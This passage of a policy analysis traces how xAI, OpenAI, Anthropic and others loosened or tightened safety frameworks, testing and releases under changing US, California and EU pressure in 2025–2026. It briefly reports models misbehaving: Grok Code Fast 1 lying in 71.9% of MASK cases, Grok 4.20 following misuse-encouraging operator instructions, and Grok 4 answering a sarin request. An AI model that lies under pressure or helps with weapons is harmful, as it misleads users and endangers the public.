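Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems, but said both at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented what they found.

Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had run some tests for dangerous capabilities but, as Nolan noted, he gave no results. Later evidence partly supports him. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that one outside tester had access to Grok 4 for more than five weeks, and in its August framework xAI (2025) cited independent assessments of its models' hacking abilities.

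Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, noticed that xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) at first named the British AI Security Institute as a tester. xAI deleted the name within two days without announcing the change. So Hendrycks was probably right that xAI had tested the model, but, as the critics said, outsiders had no way to judge the tests when people started using the model.

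Grok 4 was still unsafe after testing. Microsoft warns prospective customers on its *Grok 4* page that it found the model less aligned than others it had evaluated for the same service. Stein-Perlman thought Grok 4 had launched without meaningful safeguards. xAI said in August that filters were in place, but he reported that the model still answered a direct request about making the nerve agent sarin after that. It soon stopped answering such requests.

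Stein-Perlman also criticised the August framework's limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers on the MASK test. The test checks whether a model will lie when pressed to support a particular conclusion. In his view, that has little to do with whether a model would secretly pursue its own aims.

xAI broke the limit almost immediately. About a week after publishing the framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, well above the permitted 50%. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The framework contained no such exception.

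### How xAI's promises changed

Stelling and colleagues found that xAI turned several of the draft's firm promises into steps it "may" take, including shutting down a dangerous system in an emergency.

But the August framework also covered models already in use, and it set two limits where the draft had only examples. One was the limit on dishonesty, and the other required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

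xAI did not adopt the draft's example limits for tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The table compares some of them with scores that the company later published in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 15% | 55% | 54% |
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 65% | 87% | 91% |
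| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | 76% | 79% |
| Knowledge relevant to cyberattacks | 50% | 79% | 91% |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% | 53% |

Grok 4 exceeded all five figures. It might still have passed under the draft, because xAI measured these scores without safeguards and the draft's limits seem to have been meant for models with safeguards. xAI had also never committed to the figures. However, a developer about to release such a model had a commercial reason to leave the figures out, regardless of who was president.

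California and the EU influenced xAI's later frameworks more than Musk's relations with Trump did. In December 2025 xAI said that its framework complied with California's law, and it adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It had previously concentrated on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The new definition kept the financial threshold but lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people killed or seriously injured.

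In June 2026 xAI (2026) borrowed terms from the EU's code of practice and made safety evaluations "a precondition for release". It also covered harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one OpenAI had removed from its framework in 2025. xAI promised to report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, but it dropped both numerical limits.

The system cards are similarly mixed. For Grok 4.20, xAI let outside evaluators test an early version and reported that dishonesty on a modified MASK test had fallen from 43% to 27%. But when the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, the model complied in 32% of test scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4. The model was already public when xAI wrote the card.

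The next major model, Grok 4.5, was available by 9 July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, dated the model card 14 July and wrote that the card's primary purpose was "to detail the capabilities" of the model (SpaceXAI, 2026, *Grok 4.5 Model Card*).

The card does report safety tests, including one in which Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack. It also reports how well the model can speed up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have capability thresholds for that ability because of its dangers, but SpaceXAI presented it mainly as a strength.

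### Why xAI is a weak test

xAI had little to loosen. It had no safety framework before February 2025, had never signed the White House commitments, and had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests. Suppose the policy turn led every developer to abandon half of the safety work it did to satisfy officials. A company that did no such work would lose nothing, however close its founder was to the president. The missing card for Grok 4 was a continuation of xAI's practice under Biden, whereas OpenAI's decision not to publish one for GPT-4.1 was a change.

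xAI also had other reasons to do less safety work than its rivals. Musk founded it in 2023, years after OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had to hurry to catch up. His views could have pushed it either way, because he had called AI an existential threat and campaigned for stricter regulation, but also wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and a shortage of safety staff would limit testing under any president.

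xAI did get worse on one measure. Its overall grade in the index fell from D in winter 2025 to F in summer 2026, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. No other American developer fell as far, which fits the closeness explanation. But if closeness made no difference, the closest of five companies would still have the largest fall one time in five by chance.

Some of xAI's fall may also come from changes to the index. The institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to its section on current harms, where xAI received an F. The institute had stopped collecting evidence before xAI published its latest framework. Both grades date from well after the policy turn, so the fall between them cannot show what happened when the turn began.

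Companies are also hard to rank by their closeness to the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stood beside Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025 to announce a huge data-centre project, so OpenAI could count as close. That year it weakened its safety framework but strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also had a $200 million Pentagon contract, but it refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, MeriTalk reported.

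On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

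The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech (quoted in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

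On 24 February, three days before Hegseth's order, Anthropic published the policy that dropped its pause commitment. That week it gave up a promise that was not part of its dispute with the Pentagon, but kept the restrictions the Pentagon was demanding it remove. A company trying to please the administration would more likely have done the reverse. This is good evidence that a developer can loosen a safety commitment without being close to the government.

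It is much weaker evidence against the broader government-pressure explanation. Binding federal rules became less likely for every American developer, including those on bad terms with Trump, and Anthropic named the political climate as one of its reasons. Its staff also began discussing the new policy in January 2025, about a year before the dispute with the Pentagon, so the dispute cannot have started the revision.

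The government was also punishing a developer for keeping a restriction, a kind of pressure largely absent from the debate in 2025. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Other companies could reasonably conclude that limits on military use had become expensive. That might lead them to relax those limits, but it gives them no direct reason to shorten tests for biological weapons or publish system cards late. Several developers had also begun relaxing their military rules in 2024, with encouragement from the Biden administration.

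### Developers outside the United States

Biden's reporting duty did not cover foreign developers in the same way, so their practices could help show how safety practices would have changed without the policy turn. The Future of Life Institute graded four of these developers in 2026. The table adds xAI for comparison.

| Developer | Home | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Published safety framework? |
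| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | No |
| xAI | United States | D | F | Yes |

Mistral came last although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. The institute's reviewers found that the three Chinese companies' grades largely reflected regulation in China rather than the companies' own leadership. They called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". Government rules may therefore give a company a minimum of safety practice without leading it to do more.

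This comparison doesn't show that regulation makes companies less safe. The index relies heavily on public documents, so a company that reports privately to its regulator may get little credit for it. Of the five companies in the table, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The institute also collected its evidence before European compliance deadlines had arrived.

Some foreign developers do have frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Naver in South Korea, Cohere in Canada and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

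More importantly, a grade from one date cannot show a change. Mistral, which got an F, might have scored just as badly in 2024. Estimating the effect of the policy turn would require measuring the same practices at American and foreign companies before and after January 2025, then comparing how much each group changed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index allows a crude version of this calculation. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost an average of 11 points, while Mistral lost 37. The American companies therefore lost 26 fewer points than Mistral, although the policy turn should have made them lose more. But a single foreign company is a poor comparison group, and the changes to the index between editions affect this calculation too.

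The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are slightly more informative about 2026. Grades for xAI, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all fell between winter 2025 and summer 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, so the declines were not confined to companies under American policy. Competition or changes to the index could have affected all four.

Even a well-measured foreign group would not be fully independent of US policy. If the policy turn led American developers to release models faster, Mistral and DeepSeek might have cut their own safety work to keep up. If so, both groups would have loosened their practices because of US policy, and comparing them would understate the policy's effect.

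## What changed when government requirements returned in 2026

If developers loosened their safety practices in 2025 because government pressure had eased, they should have tightened them when it returned. In 2026 new requirements came from California and the European Union, and in June the federal government announced a voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models. That month it also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public release of another. Government pressure could therefore change what a frontier developer did. But the pressure in these two cases was much stronger than anything developers had faced under Biden, so they are weaker evidence about 2025.

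### The new requirements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on their new frontier models. Zhu notes that developers who materially change their framework have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. According to Lawfare, this law and New York's RAISE Act both tie their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer still decides which commitments to include in it.

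The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following its code of practice. Developers that sign the code must review their frameworks at least once a year, explain how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the act defines such incidents only for complete AI systems, not for the models inside them.

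At the start of 2026, the federal government was still trying to limit regulation. The Hoover Institution lists a December 2025 order that sought to override state AI laws and a March 2026 proposal for a single national standard. Then in April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed officials. The Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street executives to warn them about it. In early May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

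On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order on testing frontier models, but he cancelled the ceremony because he thought the text might weaken America's lead over China. Kahn (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played a key role in lobbying against it. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

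Under the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that it sets no penalty for declining to take part, although a company that declines might find it harder to win government contracts.

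Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. So did Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, though he complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The new scheme is narrower than Biden's reporting duty in that it covers only models with advanced cyber abilities. It goes further by setting aside a period for officials to test a model before release, which Biden's order never did.

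Officials finished the detailed rules in early August but decided not to publish them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Company representatives saw the final text at a meeting but could not photograph it, and some were working from memory afterwards. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". The rules were still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models they covered. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a developer is following them.

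### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was meant for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. The American government and the British AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

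On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department probably used export-control rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. The US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

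The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. Sacks said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that other public models could produce the same results. It argued that applying this standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases.

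Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved safeguard, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* also records. Fable 5 returned the next day.

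The directive clearly caused the suspension and probably sped up the new safeguard, but it is harder to say whether the directive made Fable 5 much safer. If Anthropic is right, the original weakness gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, and the new safeguard blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic had also already doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch.

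Anthropic then promised more than the June order asked for. It offered the government expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, its own staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for joint research, and quick warnings about misuse. This is consistent with developers doing more safety work when they fear the government. But Anthropic never faced a sudden ban on its main product under Biden. That it gave way to such a threat in 2026 does not necessarily mean it relaxed its safety practices in 2025, when a much weaker threat was removed.

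Other developers could also reasonably have concluded that staying on good terms with the administration mattered more than testing more carefully. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the directive to celebrate his department's earlier break with Anthropic.

### Release dates and testing time

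OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that, at the government's request, the company first released it only to about 20 companies that officials had approved. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official told Axios that the company did not need the government's permission, so the government had not given any.

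OpenAI's limited preview is unusually good evidence that government pressure changed a developer's behaviour, because the company said what it would otherwise have done. Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and it had no obvious reason to invent a government request it disliked.

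The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and OpenAI did not say it acted out of fear. But the preview began two weeks after the directive, so the argument is plausible.

| Model | Release | Effect on public access | Main reason |
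| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026, suspended on 12 June | Unavailable for 19 days | Government order |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview on 26 June, public on 9 July | 13 days later than planned | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | Limited release on 3 September, wider access planned within days | Several weeks' delay | Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's own framework |

Government pressure explains less of the delay to Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the delay was due to the pause after the Hugging Face break-in. The government was among the small group with full access to Astra's hacking abilities. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that other organisations in an OpenAI access programme would get the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers would follow in the coming days. Officials may have encouraged this caution, but OpenAI's own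 framework already called for it.

There is no public evidence that federal testers had the full 30 days with any of these models. Fable 5 came out seven days after Trump signed the order, though officials had worked on its safeguards earlier. CAISI did its extra testing of GPT-5.6 during a preview that lasted less than two weeks. The order also has no provisions for independent testers such as METR, and some testers complained in July that they had less time than before. The new scheme may therefore have given the government more access without reversing the limits on other testers.

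Launches also did not become noticeably rarer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Levi and colleagues expected the government's access period to lengthen the time between finishing a model and releasing it, but a developer can avoid some of that delay by giving officials the model earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without knowing when each model was ready.

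### Documents written for regulators

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all published safety documents shaped by the new laws. xAI revised its existing framework, while OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate ones.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The document covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Persuasion and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI had downgraded when it revised its older framework in 2025, are therefore back in a public safety document, apparently because regulators ask about them. But OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and the new document applies parts of it to specific legal duties, so the new document could describe work the company was already doing.

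Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material change. The wording closely follows California's law, and the changelog is a small improvement on the legal minimum. However, Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website hosting them, so readers can see the changelog but cannot check it against the old texts.

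Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy into the compliance document in February 2026, without connecting the two in its account of the revision. Zhu counts such a move as a weakening, which may be too harsh if the promise ends up in a document that a state can enforce. But these moves were too rare to affect Zhu's overall result.

Zhu split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly after that date, while the share that developers did not identify in their own accounts rose. Zhu draws no causal conclusion because there were so few revisions. The middle two rows of the table come from a recount of Zhu's figures.

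| Measure | Before January 2026 | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakenings as a share of changes to existing commitments | 78% | 72% |
| The same share without Anthropic | 75% | 60% |
| New commitments added | 52 | 121 |
| Changes not identified in the developer's account | 60% | 67% |

The government-pressure explanation looks strongest in the figures that exclude Anthropic. All the earlier revisions in that row date from 2025, after the policy turn, so the row compares a year of weak federal pressure with one of stronger state and European rules. But most of the companies differ between the two periods, and only Google DeepMind and xAI appear in both. The share of revisions that were weakenings fell from 71% to 38% at Google DeepMind but rose from 59% to 71% at xAI.

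Leaving out Anthropic also omits one of the most important changes of 2026. The company dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's law took effect. The law did not prevent this because it requires developers to publish and justify their policies, but not to promise a pause.

The rise in new commitments is also less impressive than it looks. Meta accounts for 57 of the 121, and Naver's nine are probably an overcount because only an English summary of its earlier framework is still public. Some additions may only restate what the law requires. The law also requires developers to justify changes, but this did not make their accounts of those changes more complete. Zhu argues that a general justification can satisfy the law without mentioning individual changes, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens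 the commitment.

### The September calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to slow the development of the most capable models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

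Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had just drawn attention to the risk of extinction, members of Congress were demanding action, and midterm elections were less than two months away. Berkowitz's explanation would fit Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory, but the threat came mainly from Congress and the public. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) listed Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown, along with competition and profit.

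*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter signed by company staff, had already called for something similar. It said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI signed it, so senior people at both companies had supported the idea before the political pressure of September.

The chief executives mostly endorsed a slowdown that would apply to everyone. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown would look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. Companies that wanted to slow down but feared losing to competitors would also ask for common rules, so the calls fit the competition explanation at least as well as the government-pressure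 explanation.

Federal law had changed little by late November, and Congress had not required developers to test their models or report incidents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, described an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a federal minimum for AI regulation and address the risk of AI systems building ever better successors. They also described proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

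Amodei's second essay set out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit on self-improving AI. These go well beyond anything the Biden administration required. But a company gives up much less by supporting a possible law than by delaying a finished model.

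### Other causes of the tightening

More dangerous models could have made governments and developers more cautious. Mythos prompted the June order, but Anthropic had already limited access to the model before Trump signed the order. The break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents also gave OpenAI and Anthropic reasons to strengthen their security regardless of what the government did. Simply comparing 2025 with 2026 could therefore overstate the effect of government pressure.

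The illustrative model of testing time shows how large this error could be. Under weak government pressure, the developer tests its original AI model for 3.2 weeks. If the developer then builds a more dangerous model just as government pressure becomes strong, testing rises to 6.0 weeks. The more dangerous model alone would have raised it to 5.4 weeks, so government pressure accounts for only about four days of the nearly three-week increase.

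The clearest effects of government pressure in 2026 were OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5. Both followed specific demands from officials, and both companies objected. Neither case restored a practice that had weakened in 2025. For example, the government did not ask OpenAI to bring back its promise of independent audits or to give outside testers a minimum period with each model.

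Documents are even less reliable as evidence of what developers do in practice. Anthropic had a compliance framework from December 2025, but its safeguards against biological misuse stayed off on its contractor platforms until April 2026. California's law requires reports on new frontier models, yet SpaceXAI dated its report on Grok 4.5 at least five days after the model became available.
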